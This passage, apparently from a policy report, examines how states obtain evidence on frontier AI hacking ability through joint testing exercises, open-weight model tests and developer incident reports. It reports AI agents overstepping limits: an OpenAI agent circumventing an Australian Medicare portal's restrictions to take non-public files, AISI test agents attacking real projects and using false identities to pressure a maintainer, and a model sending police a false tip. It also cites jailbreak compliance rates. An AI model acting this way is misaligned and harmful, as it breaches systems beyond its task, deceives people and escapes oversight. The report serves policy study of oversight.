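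### No unreleased frontier models

No exercise is known to have used an unreleased frontier model. The first two exercises and the hacking part of the third used open-weight models, which anyone could already download. The third also tested one closed model, which the report does not name, but nothing suggests it was unreleased.

Hersey (2024) reported in *First steps for world's AI safety bodies overshadowed by US, UK uncertainty* that the American and British institutes jointly tested an Anthropic model outside the network in late 2024. Early access therefore stayed with the two governments that had agreements with developers. Other members got practice in testing, which has some value. The AI Office ran hacking evaluations in the third exercise, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). The Office gained the power to demand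 a model a year later.

Practising on weaker models has limits, however. In the third exercise, doubling the amount of text an agent could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens (short pieces of text), hardly improved its hacking. Seah and colleagues warned that this might not hold for more capable models, and it did not hold for Mythos Preview, which was still improving when it reached AISI's limit in April 2026. An institute that had relied on the 2025 result and set a low token limit to save money would have underestimated the model.

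The published results are also hard to use for choosing a model. Vij and colleagues named the two models they tested but did not say which had the weaker safeguards, and Seah and colleagues did not name the models they tested. The tests were meant to improve methods, so withholding these details may have made cooperation easier. But a ministry deciding which model to buy would have to repeat the tests.

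### The guidance of July 2026

In April 2026, the British technology secretary said that Britain would publish best practice on evaluating models in July, according to Reuters. It appeared as a joint document when the network met in Seoul that month. The UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes guidance on four matters:

- deciding what an evaluation is for and choosing suitable tests
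- keeping settings and scoring consistent so that results are comparable
- adjusting the test until it draws out what the model can really do
- keeping proper logs and finding errors.

The guidance is written for third-party evaluators, the outside organisations that test AI for governments and businesses. A small state could use it to write a contract with an evaluator and to judge the evaluator's report. The guidance provides methods, but the state would still have to find a model to apply them to.

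Members have not settled how much evaluators should disclose. In an essay published alongside the guidance, Canada's institute argued that evaluators should be as transparent as possible but withhold sensitive details, such as datasets on hacking or on chemical and biological weapons. This is sensible, since such details could help an attacker, but it means that even an open network would withhold some of the evidence a state would need to check the most alarming claims.

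### What a state needs to use the results

A state first needs staff who can check a report's summary against its detailed results. The detailed analysis in the report on the third exercise found that raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, made Model E worse at hacking and left Model F unaffected. The report's key findings mistakenly swap the two models. An official who relied on them without checking the charts, which reveal the error, would have adjusted the wrong model.

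Staff also need to be able to tell when a model failed because of a fault in the test. In the hacking tests, 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's showed signs of a fault in the test environment, such as a missing file or a lost connection. The models could have worked around many of these faults, but their scores may still have been too low.

Computing power is often a smaller obstacle than it seems. Twelve attempts at AISI's Zero Energy range would cost about $2,000 at the median price for GPT-6.2 Astra. Building the range was harder because it took months of work and required specialists in network security. A small state could therefore gain more from using another institute's range than from free computing time. The institute that built the range might refuse to share it, because a range loses its value if developers can train their models on it.

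Even so, some states lack the computing power for modest tests. Adan and colleagues cite a UN estimate that only 5% of Africa's AI specialists have the computing power they need. They also describe twelve African evaluation projects, all of which relied on grants, credits or other resources that would run out. Such funding can pay for one good test, but a government needs to test again whenever a new model appears.

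Finally, someone has to act on the results. In Britain, AISI's findings reach organisations through the NCSC. A state whose evaluators work in a university or a science ministry needs an equivalent route, including security clearances and a contact who knows what software its hospitals and ministries run. France's institute advises evaluators with few resources to begin by asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change it. If no result would change what any agency does, the state could spend the money on patching software instead.

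### Britain and Kenya compared

AISI can draw on about 100 staff and £360 million. Kenya's institute has a permanent evaluation team and a multi-year mandate, but Adan and colleagues found no public record of dedicated computing power. They also categorized what each member did in the three exercises.

| Member | Exercises it led or co-led | Exercises in which it ran models | Exercises in which it designed tasks or methods | People credited on the third report |
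|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 2 | 6 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Kenya's role grew. In the second exercise its staff reviewed answers in Kiswahili. In the third they also wrote ten tasks about fraud, phishing and impersonation, along with the simulated tools the agents would use. But Singapore ran those tasks on its own platform and scored them by its own rules. Kiswahili was among the languages in which the automated judges were least reliable, and the Kenyan staff, who were best placed to notice the judges' mistakes, had little control over the judging.

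Money and staff do not fully explain this division. The EU's AI Office ran tests and had the same number of credited contributors as Kenya, while Canada had nine and is not recorded as running any. Canada, and perhaps Kenya, may have chosen to specialise in languages. The reports may also describe the leaders' work more fully than everyone else's.

Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not give a state the ability to conduct one. They recommend that every participant get direct access to the models, lead part of the exercise, and be free to publish and reuse the results. Their criticism is fair for the third exercise but less so for the second. The second exercise's organisers put the datasets and scoring methods online, and both models were open-weight, so Kenya could repeat it without permission, though it would need computers and staff time.

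### The benefits and risks of shared tools

AISI's Inspect software makes joint work easier because it records tests in a common format. In the first exercise, the institutes used both Inspect and Moonshot, a free toolkit from Singapore, and had to reconcile their methods afterwards. In the second, they agreed to use Inspect for the hacking tests from the start. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025) reports that this saved time and let members examine the same records.

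A small institute saves a lot of work because it does not have to write software that connects a model to a simulated computer, limits the resources the model can use and logs every command. It can also check another institute's logs for errors.

Institutes that share testing tools also adopt the choices of whoever set them up. In the second exercise, Britain stopped each hacking attempt after 100 messages, a limit it set after discussion with other members. If a capable model had needed 150, everyone who copied the settings would have underestimated it in the same way.

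The first exercise exposed Singapore's error because the other two institutes had set up the test differently and got higher scores. If all three had used Singapore's original settings, they would probably have agreed on a score near 90% and taken the agreement as confirmation. Two institutes that use the same tool in the same way tend to fail together, as do two companies under one government.

Institutes that use Inspect can still make different choices, since anyone can read and change its code. They could keep the common record format and deliberately vary the rest. France did something like this in the third exercise. Under the original instructions, the automated judge had to decide whether a task was malicious, which the testers already knew, before judging what the agent had done. France rewrote the instructions to remove that step and ran the whole test on a different model. Such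 variations take extra work, but they reveal errors that exact repetition would miss.

### How far joint testing reduces dependence

No government can easily stop joint tests of open-weight models, because the institutes can keep their own copies of the models. The United States did not take part in the third exercise, and the other nine members ran it anyway. Losing Britain and Singapore would disrupt the testing more, since they led the work each time, but by 2025 Australia, France, South Korea and the AI Office could all run tests themselves.

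Access to borrowed frontier models would be less secure, because an order like the one in June 2026 could cut off every foreign member at once. So far the network has avoided this risk by testing less important models.

The network's results also arrive late. Llama-3.1 405B had been public for about three months when the first exercise began, so members could learn about methods but could not use the results to prepare for the release. If a developer lent the network an unreleased model, members would need to agree on tasks in advance, because writing, translating and checking them could take up the few weeks before release.

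Joint testing reduces dependence mainly by helping members check claims about models they can already access. An institute that has found errors in its own tests knows what to ask when a developer or an ally presents a score. But joint testing teaches the institute nothing about models that a developer or its government withholds.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report gives shared results a much wider audience. It grew out of the first AI safety summit, which Britain hosted in November 2023. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads it, and about 100 experts contributed to the first full edition, published in January 2025.

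Thirty countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD nominated members of the advisory panel for that edition. The countries included the United States and China, along with Brazil, Indonesia, Nigeria, Rwanda and others outside the testing network. The advisers commented on drafts, but the independent writers decided what to include. Nominating an adviser lets a government raise questions and gives it an expert at home who knows the evidence, but it does not give the government access to any model.

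The report's writers summarise evidence from others, such as academic papers, developers' accounts of their own models and whatever AISI or other institutes publish. They have no right to see confidential transcripts or unreleased models. Readers can follow the references and check the reasoning, but when the evidence is a developer's own claim, usually neither they nor the writers can test it.

The report's evidence is already ageing when it is published. The first edition covered research up to 5 December 2024 and came out about eight weeks later, on 29 January 2025. In those weeks, OpenAI announced much better results from a new model, o3, and Bengio added a note about them. The second edition came out in February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. An annual report soon falls behind when hacking ability grows as fast as AISI estimated that spring. Two shorter updates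 in late 2025 were meant to reduce this delay, but even a monthly update could cover only public information.

A ministry would therefore be unwise to rely on the report for warnings about a new model. The report is more useful for slower decisions, such as whether to fund an evaluation team or which risks a law should cover. It makes no policy recommendations, so governments that disagree about regulation can still cite it. It also gives states with no evaluators an account of the evidence, one that no single company or great power wrote.

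No single government can easily stop the report either. The second edition appeared without the backing of the United States. Britain has more influence over production because AISI provides the secretariat, though another host could take over. The report is more vulnerable to losing its sources. If developers disclosed less and AISI lost its early access, the writers would have less to summarise, and governments that rely only on the report might not notice what was missing.

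The report is also less independent than it looks, because it draws on some of the same developers and institutes that governments consult directly. A government that finds the same conclusion in an AISI evaluation and in the report should check whether the report cites that evaluation before treating it as independent confirmation.

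## Open-weight models, which any state can test for itself

A government that wants evidence independent of these developers and institutes can produce some by testing an open-weight model, whose weights (trained parameters) are public. It can run the model on private machines, where the developer does not see the questions and cannot withdraw access. Testers can also retrain the model and examine its internal states, which few developers of closed models let outsiders do.

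Chinese companies now publish most of the leading open-weight models, but they disclose little about safety. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 releases by nine Chinese developers and found published safety results for 31 of the releases, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. Only nine of those 31 releases had published results by launch. A state that wants to know more has to test the models itself or rely on someone who has.

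### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights later that month. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week after the launch, compared the model with the leading closed American models and with GLM-5.2, until then the best open-weight model at hacking.

ExploitBench gives a model known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, and measures how far the model gets towards a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the best closed models achieved it on an average of 20.

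The institutes also used The Last Ones, the 32-step network attack that Mythos Preview was the first to finish, in April. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It finished the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six and seven for the two best closed models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

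These averages need some care. According to TechInformed, the later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so a model that reaches step 17 has done less than half the work. The samples are also small. A model that fails all 41 attempts could still have a true success rate of up to about 7%, and one success in ten attempts is consistent with a rate from under 1% to about 45%. As in April, the network had no defenders.

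The institutes switched off the American models' safeguards but tested Kimi K3 as released. The comparison therefore measures what the models can do. A criminal who cannot get past an American company's filters might get more help from Kimi K3. Moonshot's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, so their estimate of Kimi K3's overall hacking ability is based only on ExploitBench.

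Irregular, a private security-testing company, has since tested Kimi K3 independently. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that the model was the first open-weight model to solve any of the firm's multi-stage attack scenarios, but completed none of the harder tasks, which involve finding flaws in real systems. As in the official result, Kimi K3 can complete a long attack but falls short of the best closed models on the most difficult work.

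### How to measure a lag

UK AISI converts such scores into a time lag by finding the closed model that performed about as well as an open one and counting the months between their releases. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released that February, on 70 short hacking tasks, a lag of four months. On The Last Ones, it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months before GLM-5.2. In 2025, AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

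CAISI uses a statistical method that psychologists developed for exams. The method uses the whole record of successes and failures to estimate an ability *θ* for each model and a difficulty *δ* for each task. It assumes that a model succeeds at a task with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*)), so a model whose ability equals the task's difficulty succeeds half the time. CAISI can then look up when American models first reached a given ability.

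CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight Chinese model, and scored it at 800 points, compared with 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, so the 460-point gap multiplies them by about 14. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek V4 Pro solves half the time.

The estimated lag depends heavily on the tests, as the results for DeepSeek V4 Pro show.

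| Tests | Closed model it resembled | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own selection | Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | About 2 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| AISI's The Last Ones | None tested; it did worse than Sonnet 4.5 | More than 7 months |
| CAISI's nine benchmarks in five fields | GPT-5 | About 8 months |

Open models may have fallen further behind the leaders in ability even as their lag in months shortened. AISI estimated that the doubling time for frontier hacking ability had fallen from eight months to four. At the old rate, a model six to ten months behind had 42% to 59% of the leaders' ability. At the new rate, a model four to seven months behind has 30% to 50%. This calculation is rough, because AISI did not measure the lag and the doubling time in the same way.

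### What an open model shows about a closed one

The best closed models can almost certainly do anything an open-weight model can, and probably could months earlier. Testing open-weight models therefore gives every state some protection against false reassurance. If a developer or an ally claimed that AI could not take over a small, weakly defended network without human help, a state could disprove the claim by running its own copy of Kimi K3.

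The evidence would arrive late, though. AISI showed in April that Mythos Preview could finish The Last Ones, about three and a half months before anyone could download Kimi K3. Britain had several months to issue warnings, whereas a state that waits for open weights gets them on the same day as attackers.

An open model is a much poorer guide to the upper limit of what closed models can do. A government that had tested only Kimi K3 on ExploitBench might have concluded that AI could not yet take over a browser, when the best closed models did so on about half the tasks. It could allow for the usual lag between open and closed models, but this would be reliable only if progress were steady. AISI warns that its estimate of the lag does not predict whether open models will repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

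Open-weight and closed models may also differ in how they were trained. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026) notes that Kimi K3 came close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind on hacking and mathematics. It suggests that Moonshot may have used distillation, training the model on a stronger model's outputs. If so, Kimi K3's scores on popular benchmarks would make it look more like the closed models than it is.

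Some developers now deliberately weaken their models' hacking skills before release. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Tencent did this to Hy4 and Moonshot to Kimi K3.1 Pro. This probably makes the models safer to publish but less useful as evidence. Open models' measured lag in hacking could grow even if closed models had not pulled further ahead, and testers might underestimate the stronger version that the developer kept. A model that writes excellent software but is unusually bad at attacking it may have been weakened in this way.

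None of this limits what a state can learn about its own defences. It can copy part of a ministry's network, let an open model attack the copy, and then fix the weaknesses the attack reveals. The results would apply directly to the state's own systems, and no foreign company would see where those systems were weak.

### What self-testing costs

Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only 104 billion of them, about 4%, for each piece of text it processes. This reduces the computation needed but not the memory, because all the parameters have to be loaded. Even compressed to half a byte each, they take up 1.4 terabytes. An Nvidia H200 chip holds 141 gigabytes, so a tester needs ten chips just to load the model, and in practice would probably use two servers with eight chips each. Testers can rent such chips from cloud companies, as CAISI did to run DeepSeek V4 Pro.

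Each test run is cheap. AISI estimates that an attempt at The Last Ones costs about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with roughly $85 for Opus 4.6. But these figures use the developers' advertised prices, and a state that paid a Chinese developer to run the tests would have to send that developer the test questions. Running the model privately would avoid this, but would probably cost more for a small number of attempts.

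The larger costs are staff and test environments. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a national programme to test models independently and train the staff to run them would cost tens of millions of dollars a year. They estimate that domestic infrastructure for running models in government and critical services would cost tens to low hundreds of millions. A state that only wants to run tests could start with rented chips and spend most of its budget on staff.

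Money cannot remove all of the delay. AISI needed five months to prepare Zero Energy, about as long as open models take to catch up with closed ones. If a government waited until a new closed model alarmed it to start building a test network, attackers might have an open model with similar abilities before the network was ready. Germany decided only in June 2026 to set up a testing institute, according to The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute*.

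### Checking American verdicts on Chinese models

Most states have so far left others to test Chinese models, and CAISI has published the most prominent results. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China. Its first evaluation, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in NIST's announcement, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, that "American AI dominates" and called relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted".

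CAISI found that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to get past its safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models. It also reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.

The US government wants other countries to buy American AI, so those countries have reason to be cautious about such findings. By the reasoning of Crawford and Sobel's model, CAISI is most credible when its findings go against that interest. In May 2026 it reported that DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks. It also found that the model almost matched Opus 4.6 on graduate-level science questions and beat it on all three mathematics tests. These findings make it easier to believe CAISI's conclusion that DeepSeek V4 Pro was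 about eight months behind.

CAISI also made its work easier to trust. It chose its benchmarks before seeing the results, and it reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores to check that it had set up the model correctly.

Open weights also let other governments rerun many of the tests. CAISI ran the 2025 models from downloaded weights, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Unsafe and Unreliable, Finds NIST-Backed Study*, so another government could check the 94% figure without asking DeepSeek or the US government. To check the 8% figure, it would need access to the American models. It should also decide which version of DeepSeek to test, since DeepSeek's online service might have filters that the downloaded weights lack.

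Two of CAISI's nine benchmarks for DeepSeek V4 Pro are private, and the model did badly on both. CAISI weights its five fields equally, and does the same for the benchmarks within each field. One private benchmark is the only test of abstract reasoning, and the other is one of two in software engineering, so together they would account for 30% of the overall result (20% and 10%). CAISI has good reason to keep them private, because developers can train their models on public questions. A government that doubts the result can write its own private test.

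Britain's AISI has partly checked CAISI's findings. It put DeepSeek V4 Pro five months behind on short hacking tasks and further behind on The Last Ones, which supports CAISI's view that DeepSeek's own figures were too generous. But AISI tested only hacking, and it works closely with CAISI, including on a joint assessment of Kimi K3. No other government appears to have published a check of CAISI's verdicts.

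South Korea has the means and a strong reason to test open-weight models itself. Its institute ran tests on other models in the network's third joint exercise. The Korea Times' *Nearly half of new Korean AI services based on Chinese foundation models* (2026) reports that 49.3% of the 1,845 models that Korean developers published on the model-sharing site Hugging Face between January and August were built on Chinese ones, up from 1.2% in 2023. Almost all of these used Alibaba's Qwen. If Seoul relied on Washington's judgment of Qwen, it would be relying on a country whose own companies compete with Alibaba to supply models.

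### Who could stop the supply

Nobody can withdraw weights that a state has already downloaded, but states depend on developers to publish the next model. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed, then announced in July that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute. Ding and Anderson report that by November Alibaba had launched its latest flagship model without releasing the weights.

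Beijing may also restrict releases. On 16 October 2026, China's commerce and science ministries proposed export licences for the weights of advanced models. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) explains that the draft would cover a model that meets any one of three tests:

- its training used at least 10²⁶ computational operations
- it has at least two trillion parameters
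- it ranks among the world's top ten on measures such as performance, usage or safety.

Kimi K3 exceeds the second threshold, but its weights are already public, and China's draft export rules exempt technology in the public domain. Open-source exports could also qualify for automatic licences, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The rules were still a proposal in early December, although exporters have had to register covered technologies since October.

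Shivam (2026) reports in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* that foreigners could keep using Chinese models through websites and apps. If Beijing refused a licence for Kimi K3's successor, other states might be able to use the model but not download it. They would have to test it on Moonshot's servers, where the company could see their questions and cut off their access.

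Chinese open-weight models are valuable as a second source because the US government cannot stop China from publishing them. But the American order of June and the Chinese draft of October both reflected fears about AI that can hack. Both governments are more likely to restrict models as they become more dangerous, so a state could lose both sources when it most needs them.

The United States could also make Chinese models harder to obtain. Woodward and Rogoyski describe reports in July that it was considering restricting access. They advise states to store copies of the weights and keep the capacity to run them, rather than rely on a website staying available. A stored copy would still go out of date as newer models appeared.

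The chips come from abroad too. A US rule announced on 16 November requires licences for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule exempts some shipments to American companies. Singapore, which helped lead all three of the network's joint exercises, could find it harder to buy chips for its own tests.

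Chip controls work more slowly than a ban on using a model, because chips that a state already owns keep running. Two servers are also a small purchase compared with what a frontier developer needs. A state that rents its chips from an American cloud company is more exposed, because the US government could order the company to end its service.

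## What Australia was told about an OpenAI agent that entered a government portal

A state that tests models itself can learn what they could do to its computers, but not whether a developer's model has already done it. In June 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was developing entered an Australian government website without permission. The government found out almost three months later, when OpenAI chose to email it.

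### From the breach to the hearing

The agent's task was to research medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, then turned to a portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It got around the portal's restrictions and retrieved public and non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses almost 100 pages of government emails and messages to reconstruct what followed. The dates below are in Australian time; in the United States, the breach happened on 18 June.

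| Date | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent entered the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff saw the email | 84 |
| 15 September | They confirmed that the portal had a vulnerability | 88 |
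| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach | 92 |
| 24 September | Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it public | 97 |
| 6 October | OpenAI apologised at a parliamentary hearing | 109 |

OpenAI found the breach while reviewing billions of agent runs, after its agents' attack on Hugging Face came to light in July. It emailed a generic inbox that staff checked only once a day, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). About a week before that email, Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles had met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*. OpenAI's security team knew about the breach by then, but no public account shows whether Altman did.

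The breach did little damage. OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. Marles called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. But the portal still had the vulnerability in mid-September, so a criminal could have exploited it in the meantime.

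Marles also said the agent's contact with three other websites, including the health institute's, appeared "entirely normal". He may not have known that the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from the institute's site.

At the October hearing, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said "our response here was not good enough" (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*). KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that he thought staff had contacted technical counterparts rather than ministers because they saw the breach as a technical matter.

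### What Australia already had

Australia had its own AI Safety Institute, which was to evaluate new AI capabilities and share information, according to *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, by the ministers Ayres and Charlton. IDM's *AI Safety Takes Backseat in National Plan* reported that it had A$30 million and an advisory role but no legal powers. Its first publication was a commissioned study of the risks when AI agents from different organisations interact. GovTech Review's *Government report explores risks and controls for AI agents* (2026) covered the study on 12 August. By then OpenAI had a record of the breach, but the institute knew nothing about it.

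The institute belonged to the international testing network and had signed an agreement with Britain's AISI in May. These ties gave it testing methods and some findings from other institutes, but those institutes could not have passed on news that OpenAI had not shared with anyone.

Testing agreements with developers serve a different purpose from a duty to report incidents. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025) reports that CAISI used its agreement with the company to find two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker control the computers an agent was using. Any agreements Australia had evidently did not oblige developers to report incidents, since OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledged to parliament that they could choose whether to notify the government, according to CNA's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator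 after OpenAI breach*.

As a member of the Five Eyes, Australia also received warnings from its allies, but the public ones were general. In late June, days after the breach, the alliance's cyber security chiefs said that AI was helping attackers find and exploit flaws faster (Murray, *Spy agencies say AI can help combat AI cyber risks*). In July the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's electronic intelligence agency, advised organisations to monitor their AI agents and keep a way to stop them.

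On 11 August, the Australian Signals Directorate issued another warning, after ABC News reported that an AI assistant had made unapproved bookings at a gym and removed another customer from a waiting list. The agency could warn the public about this minor incident within a day because a journalist had reported it. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal came a month later.

No public record shows that any of these sources gave Australia earlier warning of the breach. Albanese said there had been no notification "at all" before 10 September, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The record does not show whether American agencies knew before then. Australia's own systems had also failed to detect the breach, so it depended on OpenAI to learn what had happened.

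### Whether evaluation results would have revealed the risk

Australia could have learned from public test results that AI could break into weakly protected systems. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview in April, two months before the breach. But those findings showed what the model could do when testers asked it to attack. To anticipate the Medicare breach, Australia would have needed to know that an agent might attack a website when its task was only to find some statistics.

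Evaluations can measure this tendency. In July, AISI gave agents a cyber security challenge, and in 10 of 122 runs (8%) they took unauthorised action against real projects or people. One agent tried to put malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press its maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* notes that AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate does not apply to ordinary products.

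AISI published this on 4 August, so the tendency was public five weeks before OpenAI's email. But the tests came after the Medicare breach, and earlier access to OpenAI's prototype would have been hard to arrange. Institutes usually receive models shortly before release. The prototype was still unreleased in October, so a test at that stage would have come more than three months too late. To warn Australia in time, evaluators would have needed access during development, and the European Commission does not claim that access under its own law either.

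A short test can also miss behaviour that is rare in any one run but happens often across all of a developer's runs. Suppose an agent breaks into an outside system once in a million runs. An evaluator who watches 1,000 runs has about a 0.1% chance of seeing a break-in, while a developer that does a billion runs should expect about 1,000. Even if the evaluator sees none, the true rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or three million break-ins in a billion runs.

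Even if Australia had known the exact rate, it would not have known that the agent had entered the Medicare portal. It needed an incident notice to find and fix that security hole. But a notice describes one event without showing how likely another is. A developer that also reported how many runs it had searched, and how many similar incidents it had found, would give governments a rough idea of the rate.

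Australia might have prevented the breach by testing the portal itself. The portal was dated, and Kwon described the intrusion as "not super sophisticated". A commercial or open-weight model might have found the weakness first, as frontier AI found weaknesses in other government systems during the British pilots. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* reports that in October, after researchers used AI to find flaws in a popular programming language, Australia had to take down several government websites and patch them urgently. Permission to use a good model would probably have helped Australia more with this kind of defence than a report on what the model could do.

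### What a duty to report would have changed

OpenAI took up to 54 days to discover the breach and then at least 29 more to send the email. The news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office.

A duty to report within 48 hours of discovery would have brought the email forward by about 27 days, to 14 August. To learn much sooner, Australia would also have needed OpenAI to monitor its agents as they worked. OpenAI now does this during training, and Kwon said the monitoring had let the company tell New South Wales about another incident within 48 hours. If OpenAI had handled the Medicare breach the same way, Services Australia would have heard about it by 21 June. The Australian government was responsible for the last nine days of the delay.

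Australian law already requires operators of certain critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents, according to CNA's *AI accelerating cyber threats, making regional cooperation crucial*. But an operator cannot report a breach it has not noticed. When a developer's agent causes the breach, the developer has records of what the agent did and may be the only party that knows about the breach.

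A duty to report known incidents could discourage companies from looking for them. If a breach carried a A$50 million fine and outsiders would discover it only 5% of the time, a company that never searched its records would pay A$2.5 million on average, while one that found and reported the breach would pay the full A$50 million. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by penalising companies that fail to search or by protecting those that report.

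Australia is considering "limited-use" protections, which would stop regulators from using a company's incident report to penalise it. A parliamentary committee recommended extending them to mandatory reports, while leaving regulators free to investigate independently and impose penalties, according to Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026). But an independent investigation may find little if the developer holds the only good evidence.

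Australia also needs a way to judge what it means when a developer reports no breach. Anthropic told parliament that it had searched hundreds of millions of transcripts and found no similar breach of an Australian government website. The government cannot check this unless it can see how Anthropic searched, and a developer that said nothing might not have looked. This is a version of the problem Dye described, and a law could reduce it by requiring companies to report regularly on what they searched, even when they found nothing.

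Which incidents governments hear about depends partly on how reporting duties are worded. The EU has postponed its rules on high-risk AI systems, which include a duty to report "serious" incidents. *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) criticised the draft guidance for assuming that one system causes one event. The Medicare breach fits that assumption, but its effects might have been too minor to count as serious. A duty to report near misses as well could capture such cases, but officials would have more reports to read.

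American guidance from October defines "control incidents" as significant actions that highly capable agents take beyond the limits of their task or human oversight, without being directed to. The guidance is voluntary and mainly addresses organisations that train or evaluate such agents. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at a security company complains that it neglects the organisations that agents break into. He estimates that about half of the roughly 30 incidents that four developers disclosed between July and October reached outsiders. Delays were common, and one false tip that an Anthropic model sent to Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days.

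A notice also arrives after the damage is done. After the summer's incidents, Britain's NCSC warned that detecting them after the fact would not be enough and called for real-time oversight of agents.

### Australian and British plans

The Australian government announced plans for national AI standards in July (Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*), before it knew about the breach. The breach made incident reporting a more prominent part of those plans. A rapid government review made 18 recommendations, including to consider mandatory deadlines for reporting cyber incidents and other misaligned behaviour by AI agents. The government accepted all 18 on 10 November but did not publish the full report, apparently for national security reasons.

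The same day, the government announced plans to make frontier AI companies notify it of incidents rapidly, allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls and manage serious risks. A new regulator would enforce these duties with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would assess the models. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) points out that the government has not defined a frontier AI company, a notifiable incident or "rapidly". The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

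The review also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent their models from causing harm. HeadTopics reports that the agent broke no current law, while Daily Excelsior's *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* calls the legal position unclear. Police had received no formal report of a crime and had not opened an investigation.

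The planned duties would apply to companies that want to operate in Australia. This may work better than the EU's focus on models placed on its market, because the Medicare agent was never on sale. OpenAI also has business to protect in Australia, including its part in a large data centre outside Sydney. It would probably find incident notices easier to provide than model access, since a notice doesn't have to reveal how the model works. For the same reason, an American order that blocked foreigners from using a model would not necessarily stop its developer from reporting a breach.

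Independent evaluation would be harder to secure. The parliamentary committee proposed embedded evaluators, which the EU's AI Office is also exploring. Companies that train models abroad could meet the requirement through the network of AI safety institutes. Australia might then depend on American or British evaluators, who have no general duty to share what they find.

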